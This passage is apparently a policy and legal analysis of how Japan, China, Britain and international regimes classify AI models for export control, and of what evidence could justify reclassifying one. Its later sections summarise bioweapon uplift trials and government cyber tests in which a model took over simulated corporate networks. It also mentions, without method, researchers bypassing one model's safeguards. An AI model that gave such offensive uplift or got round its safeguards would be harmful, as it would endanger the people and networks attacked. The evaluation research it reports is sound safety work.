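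METI would have a better argument than Lutnick for controlling API access. Its guidance defines providing technology as putting it in a state where another person can use it, and it treats programs as a kind of technology. A customer in Singapore can use a model hosted in Osaka without receiving a copy. The provider could answer that the customer uses only a service, but that answer is weaker under the Japanese wording than under the American rules. Even so, access to an unlisted model would need a licence only if a catch-all trigger applied.

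Officials would probably try a milder measure first, such as advance reporting. Companies must already tell METI before they transfer any of 19 sensitive technologies, including quantum dots and flexible endoscopes. According to Thomson Reuters, METI then works with the company to make the transfer safe, and asks for a permit only if its concerns remain. If METI added model weights to the list, it would learn of transfers in advance without banning them.

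### Weapons exports

For decades Japan exported almost no weapons. In 2014 a Cabinet policy, the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology, replaced a near-total export ban with case-by-case approval. With few exceptions, its guidelines allowed exports of finished equipment only for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. In April 2026 the Cabinet revised them to allow exports of lethal weapons in principle.

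The government may loosen the policy again by the end of the year. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), which relays a report in the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, says officials may delete a preamble passage on observing Japan's Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Officials also plan to add provisions on research and development aimed at exports. As Chinese state media, Xinhua has a motive to stress the nuclear part. The plan to promote exports matters more for AI.

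The principles cover weapons that armed forces use directly in combat. A general-purpose model is not one of these, even if Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, buys it, but a targeting model that a company built for a missile might be. Until April, classifying such a targeting model as a weapon would have come close to banning its export. Now the company could apply for approval, so the classification restricts developers much less.

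The Defence Ministry's new AI policy, published on 27 November, covers how the military uses models and does not classify them. The ministry wants to use AI to analyse radar and satellite data, for cyber defence and for logistics, according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The ministry's earlier policy said that "human involvement must be ensured". The new one says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", which is clearer about who answers for a mistake. It also warns against relying too heavily on particular products or vendors.

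### The AI law of 2025

Parliament passed the AI law in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The law created a headquarters to promote AI, led by the prime minister and with every other minister as a member. The government wanted faster adoption. The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, put Japan 12th in the world for private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against $67 billion in the United States. By the government's figures, only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, but 77% thought that AI needed regulation.

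Only one of the law's 28 articles is really addressed to companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japanese AI law. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy, but there is no penalty for refusing. Article 16 lets the government collect information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and offer guidance and advice. Non-binding official guidelines give companies more detailed instructions.

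The government began to reconsider this approach in June, when it published a draft revision of its Basic Plan for AI only about six months after adopting the first plan. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that officials had Claude Mythos in mind when they wrote about the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July and promised to keep the AI law under constant review.

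### The draft amendment

In October the Cabinet Office set up a working group of seven lawyers, academics and business people to review the law. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), an article in 日本時事新聞, a small Japanese news outlet that works from the official papers, reports the members' doubts about Article 16. Some thought it was only partly effective. Others pointed out that it is written for cases where harm has already happened, so officials may be unable to demand a report when harm is merely likely. In its later outline, the group added that some companies, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with government inquiries.

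On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill to amend the law. The bill appears to have been written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a report by the Japanese agency Jiji Press carried by Tuoi Tre News.

**Who would be covered.** 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) describes two tests that the working group proposed. The model must be capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a terrorist attack with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. It must also have a certain level of use in Japan, wherever its provider is based. The group did not set a threshold for either test. One member had warned that the computing power needed for a given ability will keep falling, so officials should measure abilities too. The group was reluctant to put the same duties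 on companies that only build another firm's model into their own products, and people who use AI would not be covered.

IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* ("Japan plans to amend its AI law", 2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo news agency report, says that models would have to refuse questions about cyberattack methods and making biological weapons. Providers would also have to report serious incidents and stop their models from breaking into other companies' servers.

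Under the bill, if a provider's safeguards were inadequate, the government would first recommend changes, then order them, and punish the company only if it disobeyed the order. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), published on a Pakistani technology site, gives more detail than the other reports. It lists fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year, on-site inspections and the public naming of companies that don't comply. It also says that the AI Safety Institute, the Japanese body that tests models, would judge whether safeguards were good enough. These figures could change before the bill reaches parliament.

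The government planned to settle its overall reform plan by the end of 2026, and Faisal expects the bill to go to the parliamentary session due to open in January 2027. A law is therefore unlikely to take effect before mid-2027.

A provider would get much more warning under this bill than Anthropic had in June, because an order would come only after a recommendation. The government would therefore act more slowly. A member of the working group suggested emergency orders, but the group left them out of its list of proposed powers. The reported powers also do not include an explicit power to seek a recall, which the European Commission has, though an order to fix a model's safeguards might in practice force a provider to suspend it.

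The fine is tiny for the companies the bill seems to target. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act allows fines ten times as high for companies that illegally export items related to weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors could visit a foreign developer's Tokyo office, but its engineers and servers are mostly elsewhere. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, warned the working group that Japanese companies would carry most of the burden if foreign ones escaped the rules. Its worry is reasonable, but OpenAI and Anthropic could both lose customers in Japan, and a public order would embarrass them. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for frontier developers. Google asked the group to avoid rigid rules and any duties that apply before release.

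Open-weight models would be harder to cover because the proposed duties fall on AI service providers, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may not have one. The working group discussed open-weight models whose developers cannot be identified, but did not solve the problem in its outline.

### Economic security

The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 gives the government some control over how essential industries use AI. Power companies, banks, railways and other designated operators must notify the government before they install certain critical equipment or outsource its operation. If officials see a risk of foreign sabotage, they can recommend changes to the plan and then order them. The government could probably review a bank's plan to run its core payment system with a foreign model, but the bank would not need to notify the government before using the same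 model to draft letters.

The act also lets officials keep patent applications in sensitive fields secret and compensate the inventors. Like the American secrecy law, this power does not apply to a developer that never files for a patent.

Officials have also used the act to fund computing power. They designated cloud services as critical goods, which allowed METI to subsidise Japanese companies that build data centres for AI.

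### Depending on another country's category

None of these laws would have helped a Japanese customer of Anthropic on 12 June. Claude Fable 5 became unavailable because of a licence requirement under American law, and METI had no role because nothing was leaving Japan. Even with the draft amendment in force, the Japanese government could order a foreign company to make its model safer but not to keep serving Japan. The organisations that got Mythos 5 back early were American, so Japanese customers had to wait until Lutnick lifted the controls.

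The form of an American control can matter more to Japan than how strict it is. Japan was on the list of close allies whose companies could use the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for model weights, whereas the June letter applied equally to all foreigners. A munitions listing would fall between the two, since Japan could expect to get licences but would have to wait for them.

The AI Safety Institute would face the same problem. The draft gives it a larger role, but it needs access to American models to judge their safeguards. Another letter like Lutnick's could end that access, as happened to its British counterpart in June.

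Buying from several vendors, as the Defence Ministry recommends, protects against one company going bankrupt or changing its terms. It protects less against the US government, because a single American rule could cover all the American vendors. The Japanese government is therefore also paying for models built at home. Its draft AI budget for the 2026 fiscal year was ¥502.7 billion (roughly $3 billion), according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, with more than ¥387 billion of that for developing a large Japanese model. The total is far less than American companies spend. Downloading an open-weight model is much cheaper than developing one, and no foreign government can withdraw the copy afterwards.

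## How do Britain, China and the international control regimes classify AI models?

Many of the strongest open-weight models available to a Japanese company are Chinese, and China may soon require a licence for their release. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies. The proposal would control copies of model weights more strictly than current American law does. It would also settle whether API access is an export, which American law has left open.

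### China's catalogue of technologies

The ministries want to add these technologies to a catalogue separate from China's two lists of dual-use items. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, exporters may not send technologies in the first part of the catalogue abroad and face restrictions on those in the much longer second part.

In 2020 Chinese officials added five AI technologies to the restricted part of the country's export control catalogue, including voice recognition, automated marking of exams and personalised recommendation based on data analysis, according to Steptoe's *China updates its catalogue of technologies prohibited and restricted from export*. At the time, the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. TikTok depends on personalised recommendation, so the change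 gave the Chinese government a say in any sale.

The new draft goes much further, covering 40 technologies in AI, biotechnology and solar power. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. A commerce ministry spokesman told reporters that the banned exports would include technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the restricted exports would include technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. American officials were worried about a similar ability to find vulnerabilities in Claude Fable 5.

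Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, says the draft's thresholds include training with more than 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities comparable to those of the world's top ten models. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) suggests that passing 2 trillion parameters would be enough. The computing threshold is the same as in the US entry for model weights that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed a month later. The top-ten test is more unusual. Unlike a fixed threshold, which catches more models every year, a ranking adjusts as the technology advances, provided officials and companies can agree on how to rank models.

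China would classify AI technology by its training data and purpose as well as its size. It would ban the export of a model trained on what its data law calls "core data", however small the model, and require a licence for one trained on "important data". AI agent technology above a certain performance level would also need a licence, but China would ban its export if its main purpose were to serve critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government work.

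### What the draft means for Chinese open-weight models

The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. It applied the test to the main ways in which companies sell models abroad, and the results differ from American law in several places:

| What the company does | China's draft, for a restricted model | US law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sells API access to foreign customers | No licence | No licence under BIS's published opinions, though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required one for two models in June |
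| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic | Usually no licence |
| Installs a copy in a foreign customer's data centre | Licence | Usually no licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence beforehand | No licence |
| Leaves already published weights online | Outside the controls | Outside the controls |

An American company can therefore send frontier weights to a civilian customer abroad more easily than a Chinese company could under this draft. The draft treats API access in the opposite way from Lutnick. This also suits Chinese companies, which have won foreign customers with low prices.

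The ministry says companies would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which announced the draft. The duty covers transfers that had already begun and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Public consultation closed on 15 November. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, cites a state media report that two leading developers had completed the process within days.

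The immediate effect on open-weight models looks small. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it can shut off the outflow, but is not doing so. That seems right, because a developer would have to tell officials about a release before it happened, while they could still stop it, and the ministry could later withdraw automatic treatment from the strongest models. The authorities already discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models in July, in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

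A foreign company that has built its products on a Chinese open-weight model could lose access to the next version, and models are improving so fast that the loss would matter within a year.

### How broad are "national interests"?

China's Export Control Law of 2020 lets the state control exports to protect "national security and interests". The State Council's regulations under it for dual-use items took effect in December 2024. The commerce ministry used these powers against Japan in January 2026, according to an analysis on Mondaq (2026). It banned exports of dual-use items to Japan's military and for military uses, and any export that would enhance Japan's military capability. Officials can use that last ground to block sales to a civilian company if its purchases might end up in defence work. A foreign subsidiary that passes Chinese goods on to Japan can also be liable. Fines can reach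 ten times the illegal turnover.

China's control lists don't classify general-purpose models as dual-use items, so the ban probably doesn't stop a Japanese defence contractor from downloading a Chinese model. But the Export Control Law allows temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years, and the ministry could apply them to a particular model.

European law is the narrowest of the three because it ties controls to weapons uses, arms embargoes, public security or human rights. American law allows controls for national security and foreign policy, and the Export Control Reform Act also treats leadership in science and manufacturing as necessary for national security. The word "interests" in Chinese law has no obvious limit. China's October draft covers factories that make at least 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year on one production line. The ministry justified this on security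 grounds, saying that solar technology has uses in space and defence, but protecting a commercial lead is probably also a motive.

The Chinese and American tests are more alike in practice than their wording suggests, as Lutnick's use of the American test in June showed. The two countries differ more in how a company can challenge a decision. An American company can at least ask a judge whether officials exceeded their statutory authority, while a Chinese exporter refused a licence under the Export Control Law can ask for an administrative review, whose result is final.

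China also controls AI through investment law. On 27 April 2026 it announced that it had blocked a large US technology company from buying an AI company of Chinese origin, even though the target had restructured under a Singapore and Cayman holding company. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) calls this the first disclosed prohibition under China's investment review. Officials looked at where the technology came from and how the intellectual property had left the country. Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that, since 1 July, rules on outbound investment have applied the technology catalogue to technology transferred as part of an investment. A Chinese developer can't easily escape the catalogue by moving its headquarters.

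### Britain

British export law is mostly in *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008), which controls military and dual-use goods and adds end-use controls on unlisted items. Britain inherited its main dual-use list from the EU, so that list has no entry for general-purpose models either. Northern Ireland still applies the EU regulation itself.

Britain's end-use controls are fairly strong. The University of Cambridge's *End Use Controls* explains that any item, software or technology can need a licence if the exporter knows or suspects that it may serve a weapons of mass destruction programme. The control also covers technical assistance, so an AI provider in London that suspected a foreign user of working on a nerve agent could need a licence to assist that user, even if the user never received the model's weights.

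The military end-use control applies when the government tells an exporter that an unlisted item may be meant for military use in an embargoed country. In 2022 Britain widened "military" to include police, security and intelligence services, and added China to the countries covered. British officials could therefore stop a company from sending model weights to a Chinese police laboratory. It is doubtful that French officials could do the same under EU rules. The control covers only embargoed countries, so it could not support a worldwide ban like Lutnick's.

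Britain can also add its own entries to its export control list. In April 2024 it put controls on certain quantum computers and chip technology without waiting for international agreement. An entry for model weights would complicate transfers within Google, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and much of the rest of the company is in California. The government would probably issue an open general licence, which lets exporters send listed items to approved countries without applying each time.

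Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company working in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. A deal completed without approval is void. As first written, the definition of AI covered only AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics and for cyber security. A frontier developer whose models find software flaws would plausibly fall under cyber security.

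The act also covers assets such as software and trade secrets, though parties don't have to notify the government of deals involving them. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could also block a deal to license a model's weights to a foreign buyer, even a friendly one, if they found a risk to national security. They could not use the act against an ordinary API subscription, which gives the customer no control over the model.

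The British government relies on developers' cooperation when models are sold inside Britain. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, but gave it no legal right to test models. Ministers promised in 2024 to legislate on the developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Britain acted alone in 2024 partly because the usual international route, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had become blocked. The arrangement has 42 member states, including the United States, Japan, most of the EU and Russia, but not China. Its members, who are not bound by a treaty, agree on a dual-use list and a munitions list by consensus, and each then puts them into its own law. Any one member can therefore block a new entry, and Russia has had strong reason to do so since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

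Two entries on the munitions list could cover AI. ML21 covers software specially designed or modified for military equipment and some military tasks. ML22 covers technology required for listed arms. A targeting model trained for a missile fits ML21 well, but a general-purpose model fits neither entry.

The closest entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list was added in 2013 and covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences and take data or change how it runs. A model that writes working attack code generates intrusion software, but so far as its makers trained it to write code in general, they did not specially design it for that. A version fine-tuned to break into computers and sold to police forces probably would be covered.

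The 2013 entry took eight years to reach American rules. Security researchers complained that it would restrict ordinary work such as reporting flaws to foreign software companies. Members added exemptions in 2017, and BIS adopted the controls in 2021. If an entry for a frontier model took as long, the model would be several generations out of date before the controls took effect, even without a Russian veto.

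Consensus is also hard because governments have not agreed on what they want to prevent. Brockmann of SIPRI points out that, after years of discussion, no instrument specifies which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to need especially strict controls. He suggests that states start by announcing which uses, such as fully autonomous weapons, would trigger controls, since they could do this without consensus. He also warns that officials can rarely see a transfer of software, so they depend on audits and on exporters who know the rules.

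### Do the weapons treaties oblige states to control models?

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. The convention's lists of chemicals are for inspection and do not limit the ban. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 was a chemical weapon even though it was not listed at the time.

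This test works well for a new poison that a model helps to invent, because nobody has to add the poison to a list first. The test doesn't make the model itself a weapon, because the definition covers chemicals, munitions and equipment specifically designed for use with them, and a general-purpose model is none of these.

The convention also forbids a state to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" anyone to do what it bans. A government would break this rule by knowingly giving a weapons programme access to a model, but probably not by allowing a company to sell a chatbot, since it would lack the knowledge that "assist" normally implies. States must also make it a crime for people on their territory to develop chemical weapons. This duty covers a user who designs a nerve agent to poison people, whatever tools he uses.

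The Biological Weapons Convention uses a similar test of purpose, but Article IV provides a better argument for controls. It requires each state to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory. If good evidence showed that a model let unskilled people make a dangerous pathogen, a state that required no safeguards would struggle to argue that it was meeting this obligation.

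The way states behave weighs against reading Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention as a duty to regulate AI models. Most states have not required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, even though those companies' products are much closer to a weapon than a chatbot is, and other states have not treated this as a breach. The convention also has no inspectorate that could challenge them, and it obliges members to facilitate the exchange of biological knowledge for peaceful purposes. On balance, Article IV gives governments a basis for regulating models but doesn't require them to.

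UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of weapons of mass destruction by non-state groups and to impose domestic and export controls on "related materials". The resolution defines these as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for such weapons and that are either covered by treaties or arrangements or "included on national control lists". A powerful model might qualify as technology that could be used for this purpose, but it currently falls outside the definition because no arrangement or dual-use list names general-purpose models.

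The definition is partly circular, however. A government that listed model weights because of their use in weapons could bring them within the resolution, which would then require it to maintain effective controls on them. It is less clear whether one country's list creates duties for others, though the natural reading is that each state is responsible for the items on its own list. If the US entry for model weights ever brought them within the resolution, its removal in November ended that.

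None of these instruments requires a state to license a general-purpose model merely because it could help someone make a weapon. They do require states to punish anyone who uses a model that way, and to stop a transfer to a weapons programme they know about.

### What the United States and China agreed

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest models, said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump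 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and were far apart on global AI rules (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

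A promise this vague is hard to hold anyone to. Either side could say that an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in ten minutes is "involved". In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its meaning is much clearer because such decisions are few.

The published accounts include no commitment to license, list or hold back models, so each government can still classify them as it likes. The incident channel may be more useful than the promise about military decisions, because if an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, officials in Beijing could quickly find out that nobody in Washington had ordered it.

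## What evidence would justify moving a model to another category?

No statute specifies how much evidence officials need to move a model into a stricter category. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted after one company's researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Evidence that meets the legal test for one category may be irrelevant to another. Proof that a model can break into corporate networks would support putting it on the US Munitions List, but would not make it restricted data, which covers only nuclear information.

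| Evidence | Test it could help to meet | What officials would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which a model helps people with weapons-related work | "Essential to national security" under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA); systemic risk in the EU; serious harm under Japan's draft bill | For ECRA, that they had weighed whether a control would limit the technology's spread |
| Tests of hacking ability | Critical military or intelligence advantage, for the Munitions List; systemic risk in the EU | For the Munitions List, that the advantage warrants control even if rivals are close behind |
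| A secret weapon design that testers can extract | Restricted data | Undue risk to national defence, with the Energy Secretary's or deputy's signature |
| Training compute | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | Nothing, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| A way round the safeguards | Diversion to foreign military intelligence; unfair practice under consumer law | That the feared users could reach the model, or that consumers would probably suffer |

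### Do models help people make weapons?

Researchers call the extra help a model gives "uplift". To measure it, they randomly give some volunteers an AI model and the rest only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete the same tasks, which are safe substitutes for the dangerous ones.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone, with a harmless virus, on tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no technical instruction. Seventy-seven could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet.

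Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though this fell just short of statistical significance. More of them also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

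So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved a great deal since the trial.

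The effect was much bigger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

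These results suggest that in mid-2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked but little of the manual skill. Most weapons work needs both, so the laboratory trial is the better legal evidence.

Experts may be a bigger concern, since they already have the manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that the effect may depend on what users already know. It describes an OpenAI study of 100 people using GPT-4, an older model, which found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain over using the internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a stronger effect. Biologists with PhD-level training who used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. There seem to be no published trials of experts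 doing the laboratory work with AI.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the novice trial found a fivefold effect, which is well above the range Hong and colleagues found. An effect that large would make a good case that a model was essential to national security, though the link to outbreaks is still only a forecast.

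Trials are slow. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to an account by one of its organisers published by METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. Developers launched four new frontier models in that time. The organiser recommends running trials about twice a year and using quick benchmarks in between. Until recently, companies could use benchmarks to rule out danger because models scored below experts, but on most biology benchmarks they no longer do.

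Comparing AI with the internet alone also doesn't show what a particular model adds to the models people can already use, which officials need to know to decide whether to move it to another category. A third trial group using the best open-weight model would show this. Adding another model is straightforward because, according to METR, most of a trial's costs are fixed.

### How well do the strongest models hack?

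Cyber tests are quicker and cheaper because the whole task takes place on computers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw. In a cyber range, it has to complete a long chain of steps to attack a simulated network.

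Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which took over the same network in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second cyber range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

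These results are good evidence of what the model can do against a weak target. The test networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results don't show whether the model could break into a well-defended bank's network. A government lawyer trying to prove a critical military advantage would want a test against active defenders. The National Security Agency (NSA) may have run one in secret.

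The institute's results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend. The institute could not tell whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump. A fixed threshold based on the April results would soon cover many ordinary models.

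Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 was about level with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If that is right, the case for restricting only one company's model is weaker. Similar scores don't show that either model is safe, though, and a government could reasonably respond by restricting both. The objection is stronger when the rival model is foreign, because an American control would then leave the capability available abroad.

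### What is a developer's own label worth?

Some developers publish levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon whose consequences could be as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse.

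OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a similar pair of levels, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind has its own "critical capability levels".

In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached only the lower level. In September its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported the same judgment about that model, "with some uncertainty". Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. It rarely produced new ideas, and it made errors that only expert users tended to catch.

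One exercise in the same document suggests the opposite. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the task was defensive, but the result is close to what CB-2 describes.

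In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached CB-2 either, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

These labels don't bind any government. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and can rewrite it. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the definition of the higher level, saying the new definition better matched the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the February version had already broken promises people relied on. If a statute adopted a company's label, the company could change its legal category by editing its policy.

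Anthropic decides whether a model reaches its higher level by comparing it with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. That makes sense for a company tracking total danger, because the threshold doesn't rise as rivals improve. But under ECRA, officials must consider how far other countries have already developed the technology, so a model could be far above Anthropic's threshold and still be a poor candidate for export control.

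A developer's own label can still be useful as an admission. A developer that says its model may help people make known weapons will find it hard to argue in court that the government's fear is irrational. But Anthropic says it can't be fully confident that any model has reached CB-1, and that it treats its models as if they had as a precaution. If officials used such caution as grounds for a weapons classification, other developers would have reason to be less cautious or disclose less, so officials would do better to ask for the test results.

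The labels have some indirect legal weight because Anthropic uses the same two levels in a separate compliance document for California's law and the EU AI Act, both of which carry fines.

### Why training compute is weak evidence

Training compute is easy to check, but it is poor evidence of danger, and it becomes weaker evidence every year as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

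Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as its example of normal progress. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. In a little over two years, a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching even the EU's threshold of 10^25. A fixed threshold therefore misses some dangerous models and, as developers' budgets grow, catches more and more harmless ones.

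Lowering the threshold regularly would address the efficiency problem but catch even more harmless models. Training compute also doesn't account for improvements made after training, such as better tools or more time to work on each problem. A small model may also be enough for a particular worrying task, as Anthropic showed when its Haiku 4.5 reproduced the demonstration behind the June letter.

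Compute is still a reasonable trigger for reporting and testing, since a developer wrongly subjected to them loses only some staff time. It would be weak grounds for a munitions listing, which could cause the developer to lose its foreign customers.

### Who should judge the evidence?

Developers know their models best and run most of the tests. Anthropic, for example, tests versions of its models with the safeguards removed, which outsiders can rarely do. But developers' judgment is the least independent, because a finding of danger may delay their own product.

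The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the classified cyber standard and decides which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, with officials keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which would limit their independence from the government.

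The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart still depend on developers' consent, and the EU's AI Office is short of staff. The British institute does publish its results, so other researchers can criticise them.

Some secrecy is justified, because a published account of exactly which steps a model helps with would guide the people officials want to stop. But a government can publish a test's design, overall score and limits without the dangerous details, as the British institute did. If the Commerce Department had done this in June, outsiders could have compared its view of Fable 5 with Anthropic's.

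The strength of proof required depends mostly on whether anyone can check it. Judges could examine the Pentagon's reasons for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and one of the two courts rejected them, but almost nobody could examine the reasons behind the June letter.

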